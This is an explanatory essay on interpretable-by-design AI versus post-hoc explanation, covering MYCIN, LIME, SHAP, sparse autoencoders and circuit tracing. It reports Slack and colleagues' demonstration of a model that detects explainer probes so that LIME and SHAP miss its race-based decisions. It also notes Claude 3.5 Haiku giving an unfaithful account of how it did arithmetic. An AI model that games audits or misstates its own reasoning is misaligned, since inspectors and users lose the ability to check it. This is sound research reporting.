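# AI systems designed to be understood, compared with explaining opaque systems afterwards

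## What makes an AI system legible, and two ways to get there

An AI system is legible when a competent person, given reasonable time, can follow how it reaches its results. Most of the powerful AI systems in use today are not legible. People who want legible systems have two broad options. They can build the system from parts that a person can read, such as a short list of rules, a set of named concepts or a trail of plain-language messages. Or they can build whatever works best and then use a separate method to explain it. The choice affects accuracy, cost and whether what people read reflects how the system got its answer.

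### Why having the weights is not enough

Nearly all of these systems are neural networks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes a neural network as layers of connected nodes, also called neurons. The first layer takes in numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph. Each layer computes new numbers from the ones it receives and passes them on. The strength of a connection between two neurons is called a weight, and the number a neuron puts out for a particular input is its activation. Nobody sets the weights by hand; during training, an algorithm adjusts them whenever the network makes mistakes.

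A language model is a neural network that works on text. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network predicts which token is likely to come next. Repeating that step produces sentences and whole documents.

Someone with a copy of a network's weights can run it on any input and print out every activation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of networks, points out that people who study biological brains have no such access. But the printout is a list of unlabeled numbers, and there is no design document to explain them, because people specify how a network learns but don't directly choose what it learns.

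Labelling the neurons one at a time does not get far either. A single neuron often responds strongly to several concepts that look unrelated to a human, and some of the concepts a network uses may have no name in any human language. Researchers do trace particular computations, but Barez and colleagues describe the results as often incomplete. A researcher may show that one component retrieves facts about Paris and still not know which other components do the same job. Most methods for tracing such pathways also account for the production of one specific token, and a typical answer contains many. The survey treats these as open problems rather than permanent barriers. For now, though, a large network is an opaque model, meaning that people cannot follow its computation even with full access to it. (The more common term "black box" also covers models that a company simply keeps secret. Publishing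 the weights would end the secrecy and leave the opacity where it was.)

### Two approaches, and a muddle of names

A system is legible by construction when the parts or records that people read are the ones the system uses to reach its result. If a system is opaque, a separate method can explain it after it is built, which researchers usually call a "post-hoc" explanation.

*Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) treats the two approaches as schools with incompatible beliefs. One school holds that only models designed to be explained can be explained, and that such models can perform as well as opaque ones. The other holds that opaque models can be explained too, however hard that turns out to be, and that they will suit a wider range of tasks. One advantage of explaining a model afterwards is that it sacrifices no predictive performance, because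 the model stays the same (Lipton, 2016, *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*). The approach also suits firms commercially. According to Madsen and colleagues, they tend to pick a general-purpose model off the shelf and think about explanation later, and many lack the staff to build an interpretable model of their own.

The line between the two approaches is not always clear. Sokol and Vogt (2023), in *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains*, give the example of a very large decision tree, a model that reaches a verdict through a sequence of questions. Every question is visible, but nobody can take in the whole tree. A separate algorithm can extract the sequence that applied to a given person, and that explanation is exact even though it was produced afterwards. The source of an explanation therefore matters more than its timing. An explanation drawn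 from the model's own working parts is much more reliable than one from a second model built to imitate the first.

Lipton complained in 2016 that "interpretability" had no agreed meaning, and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still calls it ill-defined. *Inherently Interpretable Machine Learning* (Zschech, Weinzierl and Kraus, 2026) collects definitions from thirteen works, several of which conflict. Miller equates "interpretable" with "explainable", while Molnar treats explainability as the stronger of the two. Broniatowski defines an explanation as a description of the mechanism that led to an output. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist who argues against explaining opaque models in high-stakes decisions, means something close to the opposite: a separate model that replicates most of what the black box does. Buyers therefore learn very little from a claim that a product is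 "explainable" until the seller says which definition they mean.

Lipton's own remedy was to split the idea of a transparent model into three, and researchers still sort models his way.

*Simulatability* applies to a model as a whole. A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation that leads to the prediction. A six-item scoring sheet meets this standard. Size matters more than the type of model. Lipton argued that a deep tree or an unwieldy rule list could be less transparent than a compact neural network. He also noted that a tree's total size can grow much faster than the path through it. A tree twelve yes-or-no questions deep can have 4,096 endings, but each applicant answers only twelve questions, so she could check her own case in a few minutes without knowing how the tree treats anyone else.

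*Decomposability* means that each input, parameter and calculation in a model has an intuitive meaning. For example, a node in a decision tree might be labelled "diastolic blood pressure over 150". Models whose inputs are themselves obscure do not qualify. Even a decomposable model can mislead a reader who looks at one weight alone. In a simple model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity.

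*Algorithmic transparency* concerns the training procedure. Mathematicians can prove that training a linear model, which adds up weighted inputs, will settle on a unique solution, but there is no comparable guarantee for deep learning. Even with this guarantee, no one could simulate a linear model with ten thousand inputs, so understanding how a model was made is a poor substitute for following what it does. Legibility, as defined above, depends mostly on the other two.

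### Three questions for any design

Every approach to legibility produces a record that people can inspect, such as a rule, a list of detected concepts, a chain of thought (the intermediate text a language model generates while working towards an answer) or an after-the-fact explanation. Three questions apply to all of them.

1. Can a person read the record?
2. Does the record state what produced the result?
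3. Does anyone read it?

Whether a record is readable depends on the reader. Sokol and Vogt argue that transparency is necessary for comprehension but does not guarantee it. They cite a study in which people shown a drawing of a decision tree tended to name the top question as the most important one, though it isn't necessarily. An engineer might have avoided this mistake, but most people affected by a decision are not engineers.

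A record is faithful if it states what actually produced the result. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish this from plausibility, which only means that people find the record convincing. They imagine a system that highlights words in a text to explain its answer. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions. The highlights would therefore pass a test of whether they help users, even though they were designed to have no connection with how the system works.

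Human judgement cannot settle whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who could tell would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Researchers can instead delete the words that the explanation marks as important and check whether the decision changes. Jacovi and Goldberg want the same tests for models described as "inherently interpretable", since that label also needs testing and some well-known examples have come under serious doubt. They do not expect any explanation of a complex model to be perfectly faithful, and would rather measure how faithful it is, on which tasks and for which inputs. In their example, a judge receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but false account of the reasons, which may be worse than no account at all.

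Who can read and act on an explanation depends more on institutions than on models. Lipton, discussing European rules on automated decisions, concluded that a useful explanation must make claims that someone could disprove, and must come with a way to change the decision if they are disproved. This assumes a reader with the time to check the claims and the standing to object.

### A benefits claim, decided in two ways

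In an invented case, a woman applies for housing support for herself and her two children. She uploads a form, a tenancy agreement and her last three payslips.

In one version, the agency runs an end-to-end network, trained on past applications to go from raw documents to a final verdict with no hand-designed steps between. The network outputs "refuse". The agency must give her a reason, so it uses a separate method to generate one: her income is too high. She can read that explanation, but nobody knows whether it is faithful to how the network reached its verdict. The network may have responded to her income, her postcode, or some quirk of the scan that happened to correlate with past refusals. Staff can change a document and run the network again, but each trial only shows what happens for that one altered application. She also has very little to argue with, because the explanation contains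 no figure or threshold.

In the other version, a language model extracts the facts into a short table listing a household of three, a monthly income of 1,940 and savings of 600. An ordinary program then applies the agency's rules. Under Rule 14, the agency refuses any household of three with a monthly income above 1,800, so the program also returns "refuse". The letter to the applicant contains the table and the rule number.

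For the rule step, this record is both readable and faithful. The program receives only the table, so the applicant's postcode cannot affect it at this stage. Anyone can redo the comparison by hand, and changing 1,940 to 1,790 always removes the ground for refusal. More importantly, the applicant can spot the mistake. Her payslips show 1,780, 1,780 and 2,260, and the last includes a one-off 480 in back pay. The average is 1,940, but her regular income is 1,780, which is under the limit. Once she reports this and a clerk corrects the cell, Rule 14 no longer applies.

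The extraction step is still opaque, so nobody knows why the language model wrote 1,940. It may have averaged the payslips or copied the figure from somewhere else in the file, and asking it would only produce another text that may not reflect what it did. Madsen and colleagues describe the same weakness in research systems that answer questions by assembling a small program, such as one that finds some items, filters them and picks the largest number. The program is readable, but each step is a separate neural network with little guarantee of doing what its name suggests. In the benefits office, extraction errors might also follow a pattern. If the model misreads handwritten forms more often than typed ones, the rule will apply the wrong figures as consistently as the right ones, and someone would have to compare thousands of letters to find the pattern.

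Even so, the split helps, because a clerk with no knowledge of neural networks can check the extracted income against the payslips. There is no such document for checking an end-to-end network's "refuse". The split helps less when a field calls for judgement. If the table has a cell for "living together as a couple", the language model may make much of the real decision, and the rule merely passes it along. A fixed table also drops whatever it has no cell for, such as an eviction notice at the back of the file, which an end-to-end network could in principle have taken into account. This loss is one example of what a designer may give up to keep a system legible, which can include accuracy, speed, money or development time.

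Neither version ensures that anyone reads the record. If the agency files the table and sends the applicant a one-line refusal, the back-pay error is not corrected.

### When the whole office runs this way

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that if AI systems take over most of the work of institutions, people could end up with little say over them, even if no AI system seizes power. According to the paper, economies, cultures and states currently serve people tolerably well for two reasons. People steer them openly, by voting or choosing what to buy, and the institutions need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials who can refuse an order. If AI systems do that work instead, both kinds of influence weaken. The weakening in one area spreads to others, since economic power buys political power and political power shapes culture.

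Citizens can question a human official, but Kulveit and colleagues expect that AI decision-making in a bureaucracy may become too complex for meaningful human review, and that any review may itself depend on more AI. They also expect firms that insist on strict human oversight to lose ground to firms that don't. Firms would then struggle to keep their AI systems legible if doing so made them less competitive.

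All of this is a projection, and Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the feedback in the scenario only ever makes things worse. He argues that societies notice what is happening to them, organise, fight and reverse course, whereas in the scenario they slide towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. This is a reasonable objection to treating the outcome as the default. It is a weaker objection to the narrower worry about review, because opposition depends on information and authority. Claimants can campaign against a rule that counts back pay as regular income only if they can find out that it does, and the campaign will succeed only if somebody still has the authority to change the rule.

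## Expert systems that explained themselves by replaying their rules

The program that applied Rule 14 in the benefits office belongs to the oldest tradition of legible AI. In the 1970s and 1980s, programmers built "expert systems" by interviewing specialists and writing their knowledge down as explicit rules. Stanford researchers began one of the best known, MYCIN, in 1972. It advised doctors on which organisms were probably causing an infection and which drugs to give. It gave good advice and could print the rules behind its conclusions, but it never went into routine clinical use.

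### How MYCIN reached a conclusion

Under Rule 009, a typical MYCIN rule, if an organism is gram-negative (a result on a standard laboratory stain) and round, there is "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" that it is *Neisseria*. The developers wrote each rule in the programming language LISP, using a library of 60 basic functions. *Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) describes how this small library made the rules easy to translate into English. Each function had a template, so the program could translate any rule, including rules added later.

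MYCIN worked backwards from a goal, a procedure called backward chaining. In one consultation, the goal was to identify an organism. Rule 003 could help, but it required the organism's category, so finding the category became a new goal. Rule 037 could supply the category, but it depended on whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital. No rule could determine that, so MYCIN asked the doctor.

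The 0.8 in Rule 009 is a certainty factor. It measures how strongly a rule supports its conclusion when its conditions definitely hold. When two rules support the same conclusion, the second closes part of the gap that the first left below 1. For example, a rule of 0.6 leaves a gap of 0.4. A second rule of 0.4 closes four-tenths of that gap:

0.6 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.76

The order makes no difference, because 0.4 + 0.6 × (1 − 0.4) is also 0.76. Further supporting rules push the total closer to 1 but never past it.

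A doctor can check this sum on paper, but it is harder to say what the 0.76 means. A certainty factor of 0.4 counts as support and always raises the total, so it is not the same as a 40 per cent probability. According to *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, MYCIN's developers first tried to treat the numbers as probabilities and gradually gave up on a purely probabilistic reading. Clancey (1983), in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, found that the numbers in many rules combined how likely a cause was with how important it was to consider when choosing treatment. A dangerous but unlikely organism might therefore get a higher number than its probability would justify, and a reader could not tell this from the rule.

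The formula also treats the two rules as separate pieces of evidence. If both depend on the same blood test, the total is still 0.76, although the second rule adds very little evidence. Heckerman and Shortliffe later set out the method's limits in *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks* and recommended belief networks instead. These are diagrams of linked variables with probabilities attached, and can represent overlapping evidence.

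### WHY and HOW

MYCIN's explanations began as a debugging tool. Edward Shortliffe, who wrote the first version of the program, added a command called RULE that displayed the LISP rule behind the current question. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, the team realised at its weekly meetings that an English version of the rule would be useful to a doctor. Randall Davis, who joined the project later, replaced RULE with WHY and added HOW.

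Both commands relied on a "history tree", a record that MYCIN built during each consultation. Each point in the tree stored a goal, the rules MYCIN had tried for that goal, and whether each had succeeded or failed.

In the consultation above, the doctor could respond to the question about the hospital by typing WHY. MYCIN then printed Rule 037, listing the conditions it had already established separately from the one still open. It had established that the organism was gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to grow with or without oxygen. If the patient had not caught it in hospital, there would be strong evidence (0.8) that it belonged to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes *E. coli*. A second WHY moved up one level and printed Rule 003, which used that category to identify the organism. HOW moved down instead, to the source of a condition MYCIN had established. When the doctor asked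 how it had established the point about oxygen, MYCIN cited Rule 027. For the stain, it replied that the doctor had supplied the result in question 11.

Few later systems can match the faithfulness of these explanations, because the program displayed the same rules it had just run. However, the explanations did not cover everything. Scott and colleagues did not try to have the program read the code that decided when to try each rule. Programmers instead built their own understanding of that code into the explanation routines, so anyone who changed one had to remember to change the other. The routines also could not explain the procedure for choosing drugs, which was originally written as ordinary LISP code. Clancey worked on converting it into rules.

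### Good advice, and doctors who wanted reasons

The quality of MYCIN's advice was not the obvious problem. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) tested the system on ten patients with infectious meningitis. A physician unfamiliar with MYCIN's methods chose diagnostically challenging cases. Five Stanford specialists, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries that MYCIN received. The researchers also included the treatment each patient had actually received. Eight outside specialists then rated all ten prescriptions for each case, without knowing who had written them or that one prescriber was a computer.

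| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" (out of 80) | Cases acceptable to most raters (out of 10) | Cases where the drugs missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Highest-rated Stanford specialist | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Lowest-rated Stanford specialist | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

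The five specialists averaged 55.5 per cent. MYCIN's lead over the best of them was two ratings in eighty, too small to show that it prescribed better, though it does show that it prescribed at a comparable level. The raters also disagreed with one another. In one case, four of them would have given penicillin alone, as MYCIN did, while the other four would have added a second drug and rated MYCIN's choice unacceptable. Ten cases is a small sample, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge, and working from written summaries is very different from using a program on a ward. The study didn't test MYCIN's explanations.

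Teach and Shortliffe (1981), in *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, asked 146 doctors what they wanted from programs of this kind. Eighty-five had signed up for a Stanford course on medical computing. The other 61 replied from a group of 149 Stanford faculty and local doctors, a response rate of 41 per cent. Each doctor rated fifteen possible requirements on a scale from −2 (unimportant) to +2 (important).

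A program's ability to explain its decisions ranked first, at 1.42, and availability at any time and place ranked second, at 1.14. Never making a wrong diagnosis scored −0.45, so on average the doctors did not require perfect accuracy. Teach and Shortliffe concluded that doctors would reject a program that gave advice dogmatically, however accurate it was.

Answering a questionnaire takes little effort, and these doctors worked in or around a medical school that was building such programs. Teach and Shortliffe say they cannot generalise with certainty to doctors across the country. Even so, explanation mattered a great deal to the kind of doctor most likely to try MYCIN. MYCIN already had WHY and HOW, but its explanations answered a narrower question than the one doctors and students were asking.

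### What the trace left out

Clancey discovered this while building GUIDON, a program meant to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules. He had expected to simply apply the existing explanation commands, and was surprised by how little they could help a student.

Clancey (1993), in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, recalls joining the MYCIN project in January 1975 and writing an essay that April on why the "tetracycline rule" was so hard to understand. The rule is not to prescribe tetracycline to patients under eight. It omits the reason, which is that the drug settles in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. A doctor who knows the reason can also tell when to break the rule. If the infection may kill the child and tetracycline would stop it, stained teeth are acceptable. MYCIN, like a doctor who knew only the rule, could not make that judgement.

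The "steroids rule" had more missing. If a patient has bacterial meningitis, the evidence is only circumstantial and the patient is taking steroids, the rule suggests *E. coli* and two related organisms. Clancey identified several kinds of knowledge behind it:

- *Support* is the medical reason. Steroids weaken the immune response, which lets bacteria that normally live harmlessly in the body cause an infection.
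- *Structure* is the way doctors group the facts. Steroids are one of several things that leave a patient with weakened defences, and these organisms are unusual causes of meningitis.
- *Strategy* is the plan that makes the question worth asking at this point. Before settling on the common causes, a doctor checks for anything that would widen the list.

MYCIN contained none of this in a form it could print. Some of the strategy was implicit in the order of a rule's conditions. For instance, the rule about alcoholic patients checks that the patient is over 17 before it checks for alcoholism, because its author assumed that children are not alcoholics. On the screen, the age check looks like one more medical criterion.

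Other features had no reason behind them. When several rules could serve the same goal, MYCIN tried them in numerical order, which was the order in which someone had typed them in. There was no medical reason for it to ask about surgery before alcohol. The record accurately showed what MYCIN did, but a student who took it as a model of how to reason would have wrongly learned that the order had a medical basis.

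Clancey found that doctors often couldn't say why a rule was correct, even one they followed every day. He also couldn't simply add the missing steps as new rules, because a causal explanation has no natural stopping point. The one for tetracycline soon reaches the chemistry of molecular bonds. Many of the steps also can't be observed in a patient. Doctors often make the diagnosis first and then infer from it how an organism entered the body.

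Clancey therefore tried a separate program that explained the 40 rules for diagnosing bacterial meningitis by fitting them to a standard story of infection, in which an organism enters the body, travels to a site, multiplies and causes symptoms. For the alcoholism rule, it printed that alcoholism lets organisms from the mouth and throat reach the lungs and also weakens the patient's defences. This was much more useful to a student. However, MYCIN did not use this story to diagnose patients, so the explanations described the medicine behind the rules, not how MYCIN had reached its answer.

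### Generating the program from its reasons

William Swartout, at MIT, found the same gap in a program that advised doctors on doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous if the dose is slightly too high. In 1979 he asked medical students and junior doctors to use the program and ask him questions aloud. In *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, Swartout (1981) sorts their questions into those about how the program calculated something, why it was doing so, and what its terms meant. The existing explanation routines could answer only the first kind. They also translated every line of code, so a doctor who asked how the program had checked thyroid function had to read several steps of pure record-keeping.

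Swartout argued that programmers use medical reasons when they write a program and then leave them out of the code, much as a recipe writer lists baking powder without explaining what it does. His system, XPLAIN, kept the reasons by automatically generating the program from them. It drew on a model of causes and effects, with entries such as "low potassium makes the heart more prone to dangerous rhythms", and a set of general principles about treatment. One principle was to reduce the dose if the patient has a finding that can cause a danger the drug can also cause.

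XPLAIN searched the causal model for findings that matched the principle. Low potassium and high calcium both matched, since each can lead to the same fatal heart rhythm as too much digitalis. XPLAIN then wrote code to check for each finding and lower the dose if it was present, and recorded the principle and causal facts behind each piece of code.

A doctor could type "why?" when either program requested a blood result. Asked about calcium, the old program replied that its top goal was to begin therapy and that it was checking sensitivity due to calcium. XPLAIN, asked about potassium, explained that low potassium and digitalis both push the heart towards the same dangerous rhythm, so it would reduce the digitalis dose if potassium was low. If the doctor then asked about calcium, XPLAIN gave a shorter answer that noted the parallel with potassium. It also left out record-keeping steps, because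 Swartout had labelled them in advance.

XPLAIN's justifications came from the same facts that had generated the code, so they were tied to the program much more closely than Clancey's infection story was to MYCIN. Writing down the reasons may also have exposed a confusion in the old program, which listed thyroid function and advanced age as sensitivities to digitalis, alongside calcium and potassium. Swartout dropped thyroid function and age because they mainly slow the drug's removal from the body, which is a different problem from sensitivity.

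Builders still had to write the causal model and the principles by hand, and would have had to start again for a new area of medicine. XPLAIN rebuilt major portions of the digitalis program, but not all of it, and Swartout set aside several hard problems in automatic programming. A false entry in the causal model would have produced a wrong program and a fluent justification for it.

Richard Ye and Paul Johnson tested whether reasons of this kind persuade people. In an experiment published in 1995, twenty practising auditors evaluated the output of a simulated expert system for auditing. The system offered three types of explanation, which correspond closely to the distinctions above: a trace of the steps, a justification for them, and an account of the overall strategy. Explanations made the advice more acceptable, and justifications changed the auditors' views the most. A laboratory experiment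 with twenty people is thin evidence, but the result fits what Clancey and Swartout had found.

### Thousands of readable rules

The developers of rule-based systems had expected rules to be easy to change as well as to read. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, the report version of Clancey's 1983 paper, describes MYCIN's original design goal as a simple, uniform format that was easy to modify. But when Clancey reorganised the rules for a successor system, NEOMYCIN, he needed many hours with the people who had written them to work out what individual conditions were for.

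The meaning of MYCIN's term "significance" had also drifted. It originally covered one idea but gradually came to mean both that the patient showed evidence of infection and that the laboratory culture was free of contamination. The drift did not harm MYCIN's performance, so nobody had to fix it, but it made every rule that used the term harder to understand. Accuracy tests can miss this kind of decline in readability.

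The problem was much larger at Digital Equipment Corporation, which used an expert system called R1, later renamed XCON, to work out how the components in a customer's computer order should fit together. R1 went into use in 1980 with fewer than a thousand rules and had more than 3,000 by 1984. Elliot Soloway, Judy Bachant and Keith Jensen reported in 1987 that it had reached 6,200 rules, and that about half of them changed every year. That is around 60 rules a week. Digital kept releasing new products, and each one could require new rules and changes to old ones.

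Each of those rules was readable, but an engineer changing one had to consider which others might now run before it, after it or instead of it. No one could hold all 6,200 rules in mind at once. XCON roughly met Lipton's standard of decomposability but fell far short of his standard of simulatability. Digital's engineers responded with a new rule language, RIME, which made rule writers state each rule's problem-solving role, something the older rules had left implicit. Clancey had recommended something similar for medical systems, but warned that it would turn the expert into "a taxonomist of his or her own knowledge" and require considerable help and patience.

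### Why rule-based systems lost ground

Some of the causes of expert systems' decline are evidence against building legible systems, but others have nothing to do with legibility.

Poor fit with working practice is the clearest case of a cause unrelated to transparency. In one consultation that Clancey reproduces, MYCIN's 39th typed question was whether the patient had burns. A busy doctor would have found so many questions just as tiresome if the program had been a neural network. Teach and Shortliffe advised developers to have the program replace a task that doctors already did, so that it would not take extra time, and to make it available where doctors normally made decisions.

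Brittleness, the tendency to fail on cases outside the rules, is only partly a transparency problem. Clancey describes a San Francisco Bay Area outbreak of a form of meningitis that people normally caught by visiting the San Joaquin Valley. Freak winds had carried the organism to patients who had never been there. A human expert who understood how the disease spreads could work this out, but MYCIN's rules did not cover how it spreads. Richer reasons of the kind XPLAIN stored might have helped in cases like this. Making the system opaque would not have helped, and learned models also fail on cases unlike their training data.

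The labour of acquiring knowledge is more relevant. A hand-written rule is readable because a person put it into words, but many experts cannot put what they know into words. Almost everyone can recognise a face, for example, but nobody has managed to write down adequate rules for doing it. This limits only rules written by hand, since a computer can also learn a short, readable set of rules from data. Maintenance is a more direct objection to the idea of making systems readable by design, because XCON became hard to follow simply by growing, even though its designers had used readable parts throughout.

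With statistical learning, developers could collect examples instead of interviewing experts for rules. An algorithm fitted a model to the examples, and developers could retrain it when the world changed. For speech and images, this produced much better results than hand-written rules had. Rich Sutton, a computer scientist, later generalised the point, arguing that methods that exploit more computing power eventually outperform methods built on human knowledge.

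The case from medicine is weaker. MYCIN matched specialists on a difficult task using rules that anyone on the ward could read. Heckerman and Shortliffe proposed replacing its certainty factors with belief networks, whose variables and probabilities people can also inspect. Rules have since returned in hybrid systems, such as the benefits office's, which pairs a language model with Rule 14.

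## Explaining an opaque model after it has been built

The housing agency with the end-to-end network had no equivalent of Rule 14 to print in its letter, so it needed another way to give a reason for the decision. Some methods for producing a reason alter the model's inputs and observe how the output changes. Others read the activations inside the network, which requires access to the model's internals. An agency that rents its model from a supplier can usually only alter the inputs.

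### LIME

Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin published LIME in 2016. The name stands for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", and the idea behind it is that even a complicated curve looks roughly straight close up. To explain one refusal, the software makes a large number of altered copies of the application and runs the opaque model on each. It gives more weight to the copies that most resemble the original. Then it fits a linear model to the results. In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

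L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

Here f is the opaque model, and π weights each altered copy by its closeness to the original. L is the weighted error between g and f on the altered copies, and Ω is a penalty that grows with the number of inputs g uses. The coefficients of g are the explanation.

Explanations can expose a bad model. Ribeiro and his co-authors deliberately trained a flawed classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using photographs in which only the wolves stood in snow. LIME's explanations highlighted the snow. Of 27 students who had taken a course in machine learning, ten trusted the classifier before seeing the explanations and three did afterwards.

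LIME's weakness is that its explanation depends on how close the copies are to the original case. Suppose the agency's network has in effect learned Rule 14 and refuses any household of three with an income above 1,800 a month. For an applicant on 1,810, LIME will show that income matters a great deal. For an applicant on 4,000, copies that vary her income by a few hundred are all refused, so LIME will show income as having no effect, although it is the only reason for the refusal. Wider variations would bring income back into the explanation, but someone has to choose how wide to make them, and there is no correct value to look up.

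### Shapley values

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed Shapley values in 1953 as a way to divide winnings among players who had cooperated. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee applied them to model explanations in 2017 under the name SHAP, which treats the inputs as the players and the prediction as the winnings.

In a hypothetical credit model with two inputs, income alone adds 10 points to an applicant's score, payment history alone adds 20, and the two together add 50. Each input's contribution depends on the order in which the inputs are added. Income adds 10 points if it comes first and 30 if it comes second, because it then raises the total from 20 to 50. Its average contribution is 20. Payment history adds 20 points if it comes first and 40 if it comes second, for an average of 30. These averages are the inputs' shares, and they add up to the full 50 points.

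With more inputs, the calculation averages over every possible order of arrival:

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S of inputs that leaves out input i. The last bracket is what i adds to that group's score, and the fraction is the proportion of orders in which the inputs in S, and no others, come before i. Shapley proved that this is the only division that meets a short list of fairness conditions, such as giving nothing to a player who never changes the total.

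The proof guarantees a fair division, but a fair division can still hide how the model works. In the example, 20 of the 50 points appear only when both inputs are present, and the formula splits them evenly. A different model, in which income always adds 20 points and payment history always adds 30, would produce the same explanation. But an applicant with a good income and no payment history would gain 20 points from that model and only 10 from the original. An applicant can't tell from her shares which kind of model scored her.

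In practice, v(S), the score when the model has only some of the inputs, is also hard to calculate. Most models can't run with missing inputs, so the software fills them in from other people's records and averages the results. Some of the resulting combinations are impossible, such as a 19-year-old with thirty years of payments. The number of groups of inputs also doubles with each input added. Twenty inputs give more than a million groups, so general-purpose software relies on samples, although an exact shortcut exists for models made of decision trees.

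### Explanations that didn't depend on the model

Julius Adebayo and colleagues ran the best-known test of faithfulness in 2018. They studied saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that supposedly mattered to an image classifier. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer at a time from the output end, until nothing it had learned was left. A map that reflected the network's learning should have degraded as the weights were replaced. The maps from some methods did, but those from guided backpropagation, a popular method, barely changed and still traced the outline of the object in the photograph, much as a simple edge detector would.

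*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a brain-imaging study in which a standard analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. The paper collects similar failures in AI interpretability. Researchers have arbitrarily changed saliency maps without changing the model's prediction, and impossibility results show that no method for scoring inputs can meet several intuitive requirements across broad classes of model. The paper attributes these problems to the many different explanations that fit the same inputs and outputs equally well.

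A supplier could deliberately exploit the way LIME and SHAP test a model on artificial copies of real records. Dylan Slack and colleagues demonstrated this in 2020 with a model that combined a classifier that decided by race alone, a second classifier that used only an irrelevant feature, and a detector that distinguished real records from artificial ones. The model applied the first classifier to real people and the second to the artificial copies. On data about criminal defendants, LIME's explanations pointed to the irrelevant feature. SHAP was harder to fool, but not immune. An inspector who relied on either tool could have approved a model that judged every real defendant by race.

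Even honest users can get conflicting explanations of the same prediction. In 2022, Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on four data sets. The methods often disagreed about which features mattered most, how to rank them, and whether each pushed the prediction up or down. The researchers also interviewed 25 data scientists and found that they had no principled way to settle such conflicts.

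Researchers have answered some of these criticisms. Gal Yona and Daniel Greenfeld argued in 2021 that Adebayo's results depended partly on the images he used, so failing the randomisation test does not by itself show that a method is faulty. Domen Vreš and Marko Robnik-Šikonja made the artificial copies more realistic, which made them much harder for Slack's detector to identify, though a supplier could presumably train a better detector. Tessa Han, Suraj Srinivas and Himabindu Lakkaraju showed in 2022 that eight common methods all fit a simple function to the model and differ in the neighbourhood and the measure of error they use. Two methods that disagree may therefore both be right, because they answer different questions. This explains the disagreement well, but it doesn't settle which answer the agency should print.

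### Sparse autoencoders

The other family of methods has to deal with the fact that one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that tries to undo the mixing. Its first half turns an activation x, which might be 4,000 numbers, into a much longer list z, which might be 100,000 numbers, nearly all of them zero. Its second half rebuilds an approximation x̂ from that list. Training minimises

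‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|zᵢ|

so the autoencoder has to reproduce the activation while switching on as few entries as it can. The setting λ decides how heavily to charge for each one. Researchers call the entries features. A person or a language model reads the passages that activate a feature most strongly and writes a label for it, such as "Golden Gate Bridge". In 2024 Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, turned that feature up far beyond its normal range in one of them, and the model began to claim that it was the bridge. The feature clearly had some influence on the output.

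Later results have been less encouraging. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, sparse autoencoders often generalise poorly, and they find apparently interpretable features even in language models with random weights. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that it had tried using sparse autoencoders to detect harmful requests. A much simpler linear classifier, trained directly on the activations, did better on unfamiliar data, and the team shifted its effort to other work. These results don't show that every feature is illusory, but a sensible-looking label is weak evidence until someone has run the same procedure on a randomised network, or changed the feature and observed the effect.

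### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

A list of features describes what is present at one point in a network. *Circuit Tracing*, which Anthropic published in 2025, presents a method meant to show how one feature leads to another. The method builds on the transcoder, which Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda describe as a wide layer with few active units that imitates one of the model's own dense layers. The cross-layer version can also contribute to later layers. Researchers substitute these imitations for the original layers to get a "replacement model" whose parts have labels. They can then graph which features raised or lowered which others on a particular prompt.

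The replacement only approximates the original model. Goodfire, an interpretability company that replicated the method on a simple mechanism, explains that the usual fix is to add back whatever the replacement got wrong, so that the outputs match the original model's again. The added correction has no label, however.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. The model added 36 and 59 along two parallel paths. One estimated the rough size of the answer, around 92, and the other determined that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they produced the correct answer, 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the method taught at school (add the ones, carry the 1, add the tens). This explanation was unfaithful to the computation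 the model had used. Models learn to explain arithmetic from text in which people explain it, and that text doesn't describe the model's two paths.

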